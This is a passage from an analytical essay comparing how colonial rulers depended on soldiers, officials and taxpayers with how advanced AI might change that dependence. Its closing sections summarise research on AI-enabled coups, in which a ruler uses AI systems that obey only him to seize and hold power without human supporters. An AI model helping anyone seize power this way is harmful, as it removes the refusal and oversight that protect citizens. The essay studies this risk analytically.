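But the people a ruler depended on did not always have power over him. A column could not move without carriers, yet if one ran away, an officer could often seize another. Plantation owners depended entirely on slaves, who got almost nothing in return, and Bührer and colleagues doubt that even "forced cooperation" is strong enough to describe slavery. A respected chief, a good interpreter or a trained soldier was much harder to replace, and so could bargain. Robinson's theory fits these people best. It is a weaker fit for the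 labourers and taxpayers they helped to control, who could usually bargain only by acting together.

### Was the firepower gap the real cause?

Weapons may explain local cooperation after all, if people cooperated because refusing was too dangerous. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (Landes, 1981) presents a similar argument, which Landes calls an equilibrium model of imperialism. In this model, any disparity of power tempts people to exploit it, and somebody always will, and will find a justification, whether greed or altruism. Landes therefore considers it more important to study the distribution of power than the motives for using it when explaining when empires arose and how far they spread. The model could be extended to the colonised, whose cooperation would then be the best response to a stronger opponent.

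The extended model explains a good deal about Africa after 1880. European-led columns had far more firepower than their opponents, so a chief who knew what had happened to his neighbours had good reason to come to terms early. He might then keep his position and perhaps gain some of a rival's land.

Landes's model explains much less about how British rule in India began. The Company had about 2,000 soldiers in 1740, far too few to frighten a subcontinent, and its muskets were not much better than those of its opponents. Most of its later power consisted of Indian soldiers, so that power cannot explain why the first of them enlisted. Regular pay and the quarrels of Indian princes are better explanations. Once the Company had a large army, fear of it could bring in others, and the model becomes more useful.

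The firepower gap also does not explain why colonies whose rulers had similar weapons, such as French West Africa and Nigeria, had very different garrison ratios. The terms each empire offered local people probably mattered, in addition to the size of its reserve.

### How far force could replace cooperation

In the village example, a ruler can make it harder for villages to refuse successfully by using more force or by demanding less. The table shows how many villages have to refuse before refusing is worthwhile.

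| Case | Villages the troops can punish in a year | Cost of punishment, in years' taxes | Refusal pays if more than this many refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Troops move twice as fast | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Ruler halves the tax | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Two-thirds of the troops stop obeying | about 7 | 10 | 67 |

Doubling the troops' reach has the same effect as halving the tax, so to this extent force and cooperation were substitutes. A government with railways or aircraft could ask more of its subjects or hold them with fewer soldiers. A poorer government could get a similar result by leaving chiefs alone and taxing lightly.

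In Algeria, France went furthest in replacing local cooperation with force. In the late nineteenth century it kept 17 to 20 soldiers there for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Britain would have needed 5.4 to 6.3 million soldiers to hold India in 1913. Even if half of the troops in Algeria were a reserve for use elsewhere, Britain would have needed about 3 million, more than ten times the army it actually had in India. France could maintain such a large garrison because Algeria had a small population and was a short voyage from Marseille. Even there, France began to form regiments of Algerian riflemen in 1842 and later sent them to fight in Senegal, Indochina and Morocco.

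Rulers also relied on local cooperation for most of their troops. In India, locally recruited soldiers made up about two-thirds of the army. If two-thirds of the troops in the example stop obeying, the rest can punish only about seven villages a year, and villages are better off refusing once more than 67 of them do so. Even punishing seven villages assumes that the remaining European soldiers can still find guides, interpreters and carriers.

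## What did holding a colony cost once cooperation was withdrawn?

In May 1857 much of the army that held northern India mutinied. Britain recovered the territory in little more than a year, mainly because most of its other Indian soldiers stayed in its service.

### The Bengal Army, 1857

The East India Company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. On 10 May 1857, soldiers of the Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Many of them believed that the British had greased the cartridges of a new rifle with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. They also resented changes in their terms of service and the Company's recent annexation of Awadh, the kingdom many of them came from. Most of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments mutinied, the British disarmed or disbanded others as a precaution, and only twelve survived.

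None of the 52 Madras infantry regiments mutinied, and only three of the 29 in Bombay did. Punjab, which the Company had annexed eight years earlier, supplied tens of thousands of recruits. When British commanders stormed Delhi in September, more than half of their men were Indians or Gurkhas. The rebels had the Company's training and many of its guns, so the British had a far smaller advantage in weapons than Kitchener later had at Omdurman. They won because they could bring in more troops from overseas and from the rest of India.

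In *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of violence in colonial wars, MacDonald (2023) classes the suppression as a mass killing, meaning that the British intentionally killed at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. The government added about £40 million to India's public debt to pay for the war, so Indian taxpayers bore the cost.

Before the rebellion, India had one British soldier for every five Indian soldiers. In 1859 a royal commission recommended one for every two in Bengal and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. By 1863 the ratio across India was one to 1.6, and in 1913 it was still about one to two. At the old ratio, the 121,775 Indian soldiers of 1863 would have served beside about 24,000 British soldiers, not 76,085. Some of the extra 52,000 were there for frontier work, but most were there because Britain no longer trusted its Indian regiments.

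The British also left Indian soldiers only mountain guns and a few other batteries, and did not give them field guns again until 1935. Sir Charles Wood, the minister for India, wanted regiments to differ so much that Sikhs would fire on Hindus, and Gurkhas on either, without scruple. British gunners and rival regiments made a mutiny in one part of the army less likely to spread to the rest.

### India, 1942–46

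These precautions worked in August 1942. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, demanded that Britain quit India, and the government arrested Gandhi and the other leaders the next morning. Crowds tore up railway lines and attacked police stations and post offices, especially in Bihar and the east of the United Provinces. The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill it was by far the most serious rebellion since 1857. The army used 57 battalions against it, and aircraft machine-gunned people sabotaging the railways. By the official count, troops and police killed about 1,000 people, and they arrested more than 60,000 by the end of the year. Congress put the deaths several times higher.

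The main rising was over within about two months. Britain had an unusually large number of troops in India because of the war with Japan, but the Indian army and police also obeyed orders, with few exceptions.

By early 1946 British commanders had become much less sure of their Indian troops. After Japan captured Malaya and Singapore, tens of thousands of Indian prisoners of war joined the Indian National Army, which fought beside the Japanese. In November 1945 the British put three of its officers on trial in the Red Fort at Delhi. One was Hindu, one Muslim and one Sikh, so the trial united communities that Britain had generally been able to keep apart. The court convicted all three of waging war against the king and sentenced them to transportation for life. Sir Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, then released them. In February 1946 he told his senior commanders that enforcing the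 sentences would have caused chaos in the country and probably mutiny in the army.

That same month sailors of the Royal Indian Navy struck in Bombay over bad food and racial abuse by their officers. Within days the mutiny spread to about 20,000 men on 78 ships and in 20 shore establishments. More than 200 people died in the riots that followed in the city. The British had enough guns in the harbour to sink the ships, but the sailors surrendered when Vallabhbhai Patel, a Congress leader, asked them to. By then the government needed its opponents' help to control its own navy. British servicemen were not entirely reliable either. Thousands of RAF men in India had gone on strike in January because they wanted to go home.

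In late 1945 Auchinleck advised that if the Indian forces as a whole became unreliable, the British troops in India could not control the country or protect its communications, and only an organised campaign of reconquest would restore order. Lord Wavell, Linlithgow's successor as viceroy, told London in 1946 that his administration could not last beyond the spring of 1948.

These were forecasts, and Auchinleck also had to defend an unpopular act of leniency. Nearly all of the Indian Army obeyed until Britain left in August 1947. A Labour government more willing to leave had also taken office in 1945, so the army does not fully explain the difference between 1942 and 1946. But the risk of losing Indian soldiers still mattered, because ministers had to decide what they could do without them and were advised that they could do very little.

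### Algeria, 1954–62

France tried to hold Algeria mainly with its own soldiers. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, France had about 55,000 troops in a territory of 9.5 million people, a million of them European settlers. By the late 1950s it had about 450,000 troops there.

The table compares this garrison with earlier ones and with those of two other colonies in their last years. The ratios include locally recruited regular troops but not police or part-time auxiliaries. The later figures are approximate.

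| Territory and date | Soldiers | Soldiers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1913 | 230,681 | 0.73 |
| Dutch East Indies, 1913 | about 35,000 | 0.7 |
| Indonesia, 1949, Dutch forces | about 140,000 | 2 |
| Angola, 1930 | 6,740 | 2.2 |
| Angola, 1973 | about 65,000 | 11 |
| Algeria, 1880–1903 | 70,000–80,000 | 17–20 |
| Algeria, November 1954 | about 55,000 | 6 |
| Algeria, late 1950s | about 450,000 | 45 |

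Colonial garrisons averaged about one soldier per 1,000 people around 1913, so the Algerian ratio was about 45 times the average. At the Algerian ratio, Britain would have needed 18 million soldiers to hold India's 400 million people in 1946, but its entire armed forces had peaked at about five million during the Second World War.

The FLN probably never had more than about 25,000 regular fighters inside Algeria. France built an electrified fence along the Tunisian border to keep out men and weapons, and used helicopters to land troops on hilltops before the guerrillas could get away. In 1959–60 General Maurice Challe concentrated his mobile troops on one region after another and broke up most of the larger FLN units, so France was winning by ordinary military measures.

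Finding the FLN's members was harder than beating them in a fight. In Algiers in 1957 French paratroopers made mass arrests and tortured suspects to get the names of others. These methods destroyed the FLN's bomb network in the city, and about 3,000 prisoners disappeared. In the countryside the army moved some two million people, about a quarter of the Muslim population, into camps and supervised villages to stop them feeding or hiding guerrillas.

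Not all Algerians had withdrawn their cooperation. At the peak, around 200,000 Muslims served France as soldiers, auxiliaries or village guards, far more than fought for the FLN. Some wanted pay or protection, and others had quarrels with the FLN, which killed many Algerians who opposed it. But even with their help, France could not set up a government that most Muslims would accept. In December 1960, large crowds demonstrated for the FLN in Algiers and other cities that the army had supposedly pacified.

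In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from negotiating. Many of their conscripts, who had heard de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios, refused to follow them, and the coup collapsed in days. Hume had written that even a despot must persuade his own soldiers to follow him, and this was true of a garrison mostly from France. Algeria became independent in July 1962. The FLN's supporters then killed thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of the Algerians who had served France.

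Those killings show why a ruler's local support can collapse quickly near the end of colonial rule. A man who sides with the government gains if it stays but may lose everything if it leaves. Once he thinks it will leave, higher pay and better weapons do little to persuade him to support it.

### Did armies become worse at fighting insurgents?

Three cases are too few to show that firepower was generally a poor substitute for cooperation. In 2009 Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson tested a related idea on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States won about four-fifths of these wars before the First World War and about two-fifths after it. In Lyall and Wilson's regressions, more mechanised armies, meaning those with fewer soldiers per vehicle, did worse.

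Their explanation is that armies learn about a population by dealing with it. A nineteenth-century army on foot had to buy or seize food from villages along its route, so it dealt with local people every day. An army in trucks and armoured vehicles brings its supplies from a base, so it learns less about who supports the rebels and cannot reward or punish the right people. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04 and found that the one with fewer vehicles had more contact with Iraqis and more success.

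The main difficulty is that armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that nationalism spread and rebels got better weapons and foreign support. A regression can adjust for some of this, but the data contain no mechanised nineteenth-century army for comparison. Later work on the mechanism is mixed. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016, though one might expect mechanised forces to kill more civilians by mistake if vehicles made armies ignorant. Soldiers with armoured vehicles can also still get out and talk to people. Van Wie and Walden studied the rotation of American and British units through Iraq and concluded that the effect of an army's equipment depends on how commanders use it, as Van Wie explains in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and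 Employment*.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Vietnam provides much better evidence on bombing, because the United States recorded where its bombs fell and who controlled each village. Vietnam was no longer a colony by then, but the United States had the same problem as a colonial ruler. It needed villagers to obey and pass information to the government of South Vietnam rather than the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong.

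*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers 10,075 hamlets from July to December 1969. American officers in each district filled in questionnaires about local security, and the army used the answers to rate every hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full Viet Cong control. The study counts a hamlet as bombed if an air attack fell within two kilometres of its centre.

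Of the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed that month. Of the hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 percent of those bombed had become contested or come under government control, compared with 50 percent of the others.

Hamlets fully under Viet Cong control were bombed about ten times as often as those fully under government control, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets could mislead. Kocher and colleagues therefore paired bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar terrain, population, wealth and earlier control, both in the hamlet and in the surrounding district. In this comparison, bombing made a hamlet under full Viet Cong control 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way. The researchers also used control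 in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, then estimated the effect of that predicted bombing, and again found that bombing helped the Viet Cong.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object to this last step because whatever made the Viet Cong strong in a hamlet in July could also have made them strong in December, with or without bombs. They found a better test in how the air force chose its targets. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. A hamlet at 2.49 became a 2 and one at 2.51 became a 3, although they were almost equally secure. Planners saw only the rounded score, and hamlets just below a cutoff got more bombs than those just above.

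Comparing hamlets on either side of the cutoffs, Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when bombing rose from nothing to the average for their sample:

- The chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad rose by 27 percentage points, from a typical level of 38 percent.
- The chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points.
- The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points.

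The fall in tax collection in Vietnam is especially relevant to colonial rule because the RAF had bombed Iraqi villages to make them pay taxes. The bombs in Vietnam seem to have driven out the officials or made people unwilling to deal with them.

Kocher and colleagues' explanation of the result resembles the earlier model of air control. Bombs fall on the loyal and the disloyal alike, so people gain little safety by avoiding the insurgents.

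Neither study settles the matter for every war, since Lyall found in separate research that Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery had fewer insurgent attacks afterwards than similar villages that were not shelled. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen fighters depended on their own communities, which could press them to stop, while the Viet Cong had a national organisation and help from North Vietnam. They also point out that attacks can fall because insurgents control a village so completely that they don't need to attack it. If they are right that fighters' dependence on their communities made the difference, bombing was more likely to work against a small tribe in Aden than against a nationwide movement, which fits the RAF's record.

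### Killing and confinement in place of cooperation

Some rulers avoided the problem of telling friends from enemies by punishing nearly everybody. MacDonald assembled 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003, counting only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. States targeted civilians in 76 percent of these cases, compared with 31 percent of cases in wars between states. They burned villages in 72 percent of the colonial cases, destroyed food in 45 percent and forcibly resettled people in 31 percent.

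Alexander Downes had earlier found civilian targeting in only 29 percent of 84 colonial cases. MacDonald attributes the difference to a longer list of wars and to recent historical research, which has exposed abuses in campaigns once thought restrained, such as the British one in Palestine. The appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, explains the addition of eighteen wars that the main existing datasets had left out, among them Rhodes's wars against the Ndebele, the Quit India rising and the French massacres around Sétif in Algeria in 1945.

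The coding still depends heavily on judgement. The appendix lists Quit India as a war in which Britain did not target civilians, which seems generous given the machine-gunning from the air. The 1,000-death threshold also leaves out places where people gave in early, so the percentages describe colonial wars, not colonial rule in general.

MacDonald finds that colonial rulers were more likely to target civilians where they governed through settlers or local chiefs than where they had a larger bureaucracy. These allies had rivals to punish and land or labour to gain, and officials who needed their help were reluctant to restrain them. Local cooperation often made violence against other local people easier, which complicates the idea that rulers used violence where they lacked cooperation.

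Menger (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on British, German and Dutch colonial wars between 1890 and 1914, also connects extreme violence to small garrisons. Armies too small to control a territory closely relied on terror instead. But Menger thinks racism eventually mattered more than troop numbers. Officers believed that "natives" understood only force, so they aimed for a high death toll even when it was militarily unnecessary. This would explain why violence was so similar across empires that considered themselves gentler than their rivals.

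Colonial rulers who used extreme violence often kept the territory. Of the twenty-four of MacDonald's cases that involved mass killing, sixteen began before 1945, and in fourteen of those the colonial power still held the territory when the fighting ended. The exceptions were Spain's wars in Venezuela in 1821–22 and Cuba in 1895–98. Of the eight that began in 1945 or later, only the French suppression of the Madagascar revolt of 1947 clearly kept a colony under its ruler, and only until independence in 1960. In Cameroon, France left behind a friendly government that went on fighting the rebels. The comparison does not show that mass killing caused the earlier victories, because the movements after 1945 may have been stronger from the start.

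In Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, Italy fought a guerrilla movement for most of the 1920s without defeating it. In 1930 it began to drive about 100,000 people, roughly half the population, into camps on the coast, where at least 40,000 died. This cut the guerrillas off from food and news, and the resistance collapsed soon after the Italians hanged its leader, Omar al-Mukhtar, in 1931. Elsewhere, good informers helped armies identify their enemies, but with nearly everyone in Cyrenaica confined, the Italian army could treat anybody outside the camps as one.

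But a colonial government could collect little tax from people it had imprisoned. In South West Africa, now Namibia, German troops killed most of the Herero people and perhaps half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908. This left the settlers short of labour, and they had to bring in workers from Ovamboland in the north and from the Cape. Germany had also sent some 15,000 soldiers to a colony of about 200,000 people, a ratio of soldiers to inhabitants well above that in Algeria in the 1950s.

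Britain confined people on a larger scale in its last decades of empire, with fewer deaths. In Malaya it moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages to cut them off from communist guerrillas. In Kenya it forced about a million Kikuyu into such villages during the Mau Mau revolt of the 1950s and detained tens of thousands more. Estimates of the deaths there vary widely. MacDonald reports that a demographic study rejected a figure of 300,000 and put the number between 30,000 and 60,000. Britain defeated both revolts with a great deal of help from Malays and from Kikuyu who opposed Mau Mau, but Malaya was independent by 1957 and Kenya by 1963.

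### Why did the empires end when they did?

It is not obvious why Britain left Kenya seven years after beating Mau Mau. Zeleza (1986), in *Independence on a Silver Platter*, disputes historians' claims that officials in London had planned the withdrawal from Africa since the 1940s, under American pressure or out of foresight, and that African nationalism was little more than a nuisance. Zeleza points out that Britain sent 50,000 troops against Mau Mau in a colony it supposedly cared little about. That figure probably includes police and Kikuyu guards, since the regular soldiers numbered closer to 10,000. Even so, it meant about nine armed men per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 0.3 soldiers per 1,000 in 1930.

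Zeleza's article is a polemic, and planning and nationalism are easier to reconcile than it suggests. A government can intend to leave eventually and still fight to choose its successors. Zeleza quotes the political scientist Tony Smith, who thought Britain bought out Kenya's European farmers to create an African landed class it could work with after independence. Ronald Robinson, whose theory made empire depend on local collaborators, thought American influence had mattered too. But even with American pressure and its own plans, Britain would have needed somebody ready to take over, and nationalist parties had spent years organising to do so.

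Other explanations, such as modern weapons, fit some colonies much better than others. In Indochina, Chinese-supplied artillery helped the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, to destroy a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Modern weapons mattered very little in India, where the crowds of 1942 had few guns and Britain's own sailors held the most dangerous weapons in 1946.

Debt was important in India. Indian taxpayers had mostly paid for the Indian troops Britain used as a reserve, but under an agreement of 1939–40 Britain paid for those fighting abroad. By the end of the war it owed India more than £1 billion, just as it was borrowing from the United States to support itself. But poverty cannot explain why France left Algeria, because the French economy was growing fast while the war there went on.

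International pressure probably decided when Indonesia became independent. The Dutch captured the republic's leaders and main towns in December 1948 but could not control the countryside. The United States then threatened to cut off the aid that was rebuilding the Netherlands, and the Dutch recognised Indonesian independence in December 1949. France, a more important American ally, kept fighting in Algeria despite years of criticism at the United Nations.

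MacDonald's figures count against another possible explanation, a general loss of will among the colonial powers to use the violence that had worked before. States targeted civilians in 69 percent of the colonial cases in the nineteenth century and 87 percent in the twentieth, and mass killing rose from 8 to 21 percent. Better records and larger populations account for some of the rise, but there is no sign of a decline. Public opinion could still limit what a particular government did. Reports of torture turned many French people against the Algerian war, and the British Parliament debated the killing of eleven detainees at the Hola camp in Kenya in 1959. Extreme violence in the Dutch, British and French wars has become one of the most hotly debated subjects in history since 2000, according to *Beyond the League Table of Barbarity* (Brocades Zaalberg and Luttikhuis, 2022), which compares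 them.

Portugal is a useful test because several of these explanations hardly apply to it. It was neutral in the Second World War and came out without large war debts. It was a dictatorship that censored the press, ignored the United Nations and showed no reluctance to kill. From 1961 it fought revolts in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, eventually with about 150,000 troops, roughly 40 percent of them local recruits by the end. It was not losing in Angola, but the wars took about two-fifths of the state budget. Conscripts served two years or more in Africa, and many other young men left the country to avoid the draft. On 25 April 1974 Portuguese army officers, many of whom had served in Africa, overthrew the government, and within nineteen months all three colonies were independent.

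## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The Portuguese government fell in 1974 because its own officers turned against it. A ruler with an army of machines might not face that danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all this work, that person could seize a country with hardly any supporters and hold it without them. Strikes and civil disobedience would stop working, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

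The study in effect accepts Hume's view that rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, but argues that technology could end that dependence. Colonial history supports Hume, but it can't settle whether future technology could prove him wrong, because colonial rulers still needed people to fire their guns and keep their tax registers.

Forethought assumes AI that does not exist yet. This AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but no government can yet run an army or a civil service without people. Today's systems make soldiers and officials more productive, much as the Maxim gun and the telegraph did, so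 the colonial record is a better guide to current AI than to the AI Forethought assumes.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Forethought had already argued that military competition could force governments to hurry. Colonial armies adopted weapons quickly. They were using the Maxim gun in battle within a decade of its invention, and Britain put its air force in charge of Iraq eleven years after Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, in Libya. But those armies were adding a weapon to an existing force, which is much easier than replacing the force.

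### Fighting

A colonial ruler's military strength depended roughly on three things:

F = n × a × s

Here *n* is the number of soldiers, *a* is what each can do with his weapon, and *s* is the share who obey. A Maxim gun multiplied *a* by about twelve for each man in its crew. It did not increase *s*, and a crew that mutinied took the gun with it. An autonomous weapon that obeyed only the ruler would remove *s* from the equation.

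Aircraft were a small step in this direction, because they required fewer people to obey and gave those people less reason to refuse. According to Parsons's *British Air Control*, the RAF lost only 14 men in action during ten years of air control in Iraq. Its crews rarely saw their victims up close. But the RAF still needed mechanics, armoured-car crews and thousands of levies.

In the example of the 1,000 villages, refusing was worthwhile only if more than 200 villages refused. When two-thirds of the troops stopped obeying, that threshold fell to 67. If machines that always obeyed replaced all the troops, it would stay at 200 however unpopular the ruler became. If the machines could also punish 100 villages a year instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 1,000, and refusing would not be worthwhile even if every village refused.

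A ruler could seize power without automating the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. Holding a hostile country takes far more troops. France had about 45 soldiers per 1,000 people in Algeria in the late 1950s and still could not govern it. Partial automation is therefore a more immediate danger in a coup than in an occupation, where people would still do most of the guarding and searching.

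Drones had only partly replaced soldiers in the war in Ukraine by 2025. They were causing most of the casualties on both sides, but people flew most of them, and both armies were still short of infantry to hold trenches and towns.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI would make people more important in war. They treated AI as a tool for making predictions, which are useful only with good data and human judgement about what to do, and both tend to be scarce in war. AI can now also plan and write software, so part of their argument no longer holds up well, but the part about data still does.

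### Information

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, and killed Iran's supreme leader. By July the American commander was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

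One of the places hit on the first day was a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, where 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record. Almost anyone living nearby could have corrected the record.

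The software's share of the blame is harder to determine. Palantir says there is no evidence that its system was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. With a faster system, officers have more targets to approve and less time to check each one.

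Steven Feldstein, a former American official, thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards victory. The Iran war is a fair test of that belief, but a poor test of whether AI can help to govern people, because the United States was attacking another state from outside and was not trying to tax Iranians or run their courts. The war was more like air control than garrisoning, except that the target was a large state with missiles.

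A government that already controls the ground can learn much more from cameras, phones and payment records, which show where people go and whom they meet. Informers once did this work. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of protests. Governments bought more after unrest, and the purchases then made further protests less likely. This is the best evidence that existing AI can take over some of the informer's work, although the police still had to act on what the systems found.

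It is easier to find out who protested than why. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could make dictators more deluded, because people who are afraid to speak freely produce misleading data, and software that uses the data reproduces its errors while appearing objective. Colonial chiefs under-reported their populations for similar reasons, and a machine that relied on their figures would have undercounted too.

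But AI would have done better in some cases. The Iraqi villages that John Glubb visited had not paid their taxes because their crops had died. Satellite pictures would have shown the dead crops, and a language model could have questioned every household in Arabic without risk to an officer. The villagers might have lied to it, as they might have lied to Glubb, but the government would still have had much more information.

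### Administration

Colonial governments were short of officials as well as soldiers. If an AI system could assess a household's taxes for $10 of computing, assessing the roughly 18 million African households under British, French and Belgian rule in the late 1930s would cost $180 million. The table shows how this cost would fall at two possible rates.

| Years from now | Cost if the price falls 5-fold a year | Cost if the price falls 13-fold a year |
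|---|---|---|
| 0 | $180 million | $180 million |
| 1 | $36 million | $14 million |
| 2 | $7.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $1.4 million | $80,000 |

The faster rate comes from Roodman and Bye's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on AI tests. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had earlier estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold per year.

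The slower rate is probably the better guide for clerical work. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, and that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their tests cover mathematics, science and games, which are not much like questioning a farmer about his land, and they warn that such scores are an imperfect guide to real costs. Even so, if the price fell 5-fold a year, the assessments would cost less than a hundredth of the original bill within three years.

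AI workers could also be far more numerous than colonial administrators were. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) if all of them ran on cheap models. That would be about one for every four people in the world, whereas colonial Africa had one European administrator for every 30,000 people.

Colonial subjects could hide grain or move across a border because there were too few officials to notice. AI clerks would remove this kind of accidental protection. Forethought notes that governments still have many legal powers they rarely use for lack of staff, and that cheap AI would let a leader use them fully, or use them only against opponents. Human employees can also delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist, whereas AI clerks would do so only if somebody had built them to.

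Assessing a tax is still easier than collecting it, and a court ruling settles a dispute only if people obey it. Officials can also use a new tool to avoid governing. Parsons quotes the historian Peter Sluglett as saying that air control in Iraq became "a substitute for administration", because bombing was quicker than investigating a grievance. AI need not have this effect, because it also makes investigation easier, and a ruler who wanted to hear complaints could hear far more of them.

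### Tax and labour

Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour if factories made them in very large numbers. People are cheaper than an $18-an-hour robot for most manual work in poor countries. Robots would undercut nearly all workers at less than $1 an hour if they could do the same work, but present robots can do only a small part of what a labourer does.

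A ruler who no longer needed workers would lose a reason to bargain with them. In the village example, if all 1,000 villages refuse to pay, the ruler loses their taxes, and the threat of that loss gives the villages bargaining power. If machines supplied the revenue instead, the villages could no longer withhold anything the ruler wanted.

Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the idea that governments funded by oil or minerals have less need to please taxpayers. The evidence is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil had its effect only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and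 kept more of the money. If they are right, the political effect of AI would depend heavily on whether its profits went to the state, companies or citizens.

Oil states are also an incomplete test because they still need soldiers and workers. Some colonies offer a closer comparison. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that settlers in Australia and North America mainly wanted land, so they tried to remove its inhabitants instead of ruling them. In India and most of tropical Africa, the colonial powers wanted taxes and labour, which gave them a reason to keep people alive and working. That reason was weak protection, since Germany killed most of the Herero even though its settlers needed workers. Still, the contrast suggests that people may be in more danger when those in power have no use for them than when they are exploited.

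For now, governments need their people's work. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so a government that replaced workers with machines without finding a way to tax the machines would soon be short of money.

### A ruler who lives among the subjects

Colonial rulers had a base that their subjects could not reach. The Indian soldiers who mutinied in 1857 captured Delhi but could not stop Britain from sending more troops. By contrast, a dictator who uses AI at home has ministries, power lines and data centres in the same country as the people who may want to destroy them. In 1942 Indian crowds tore up the railways that troops needed to reach them, and a modern crowd might cut the cables that data centres depend on.

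People at home also limited what colonial rulers could do. French conscripts helped defeat the generals' coup in Algiers in 1961, and British voters and taxpayers had to tolerate the cost of the empire. A democracy that uses AI abroad still faces a similar limit. O'Connor reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November 2026 elections. A dictator ruling only at home would have no separate public to answer to.

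Colonial rulers could also leave more easily than a domestic dictator can. Britain could give up Kenya without much effect on daily life in London, while a dictator who gives up power may go to prison. The comparison with colonies may therefore overstate how willing a domestic dictator would be to compromise.

### Chips and electricity

AI lets a ruler do without some people but makes the ruler depend on others, including those who supply the chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The most capable systems are getting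 more expensive, even though the price of a given level of capability falls every year.

A ruler who only wanted to watch and tax people might manage with cheap, older models, but one who needed to stay ahead of rival states would have to keep buying newer ones. Stewart reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to a disruption of chip supplies. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so export controls don't stop all sales, just as the old controls on selling rifles in Africa didn't. An embargo on chips would also work more slowly than one on cartridges, because a chip is not used up when it runs and can last for years.

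Dependence on foreign suppliers does not help the ruler's own subjects much. A foreign government can demand something in return for chips, but it may ask for minerals or military bases instead of better treatment for the population. Power-station workers have more leverage because they live in the country and a data centre cannot run without them. They could bargain until robots could do their jobs.

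### The people who build the models

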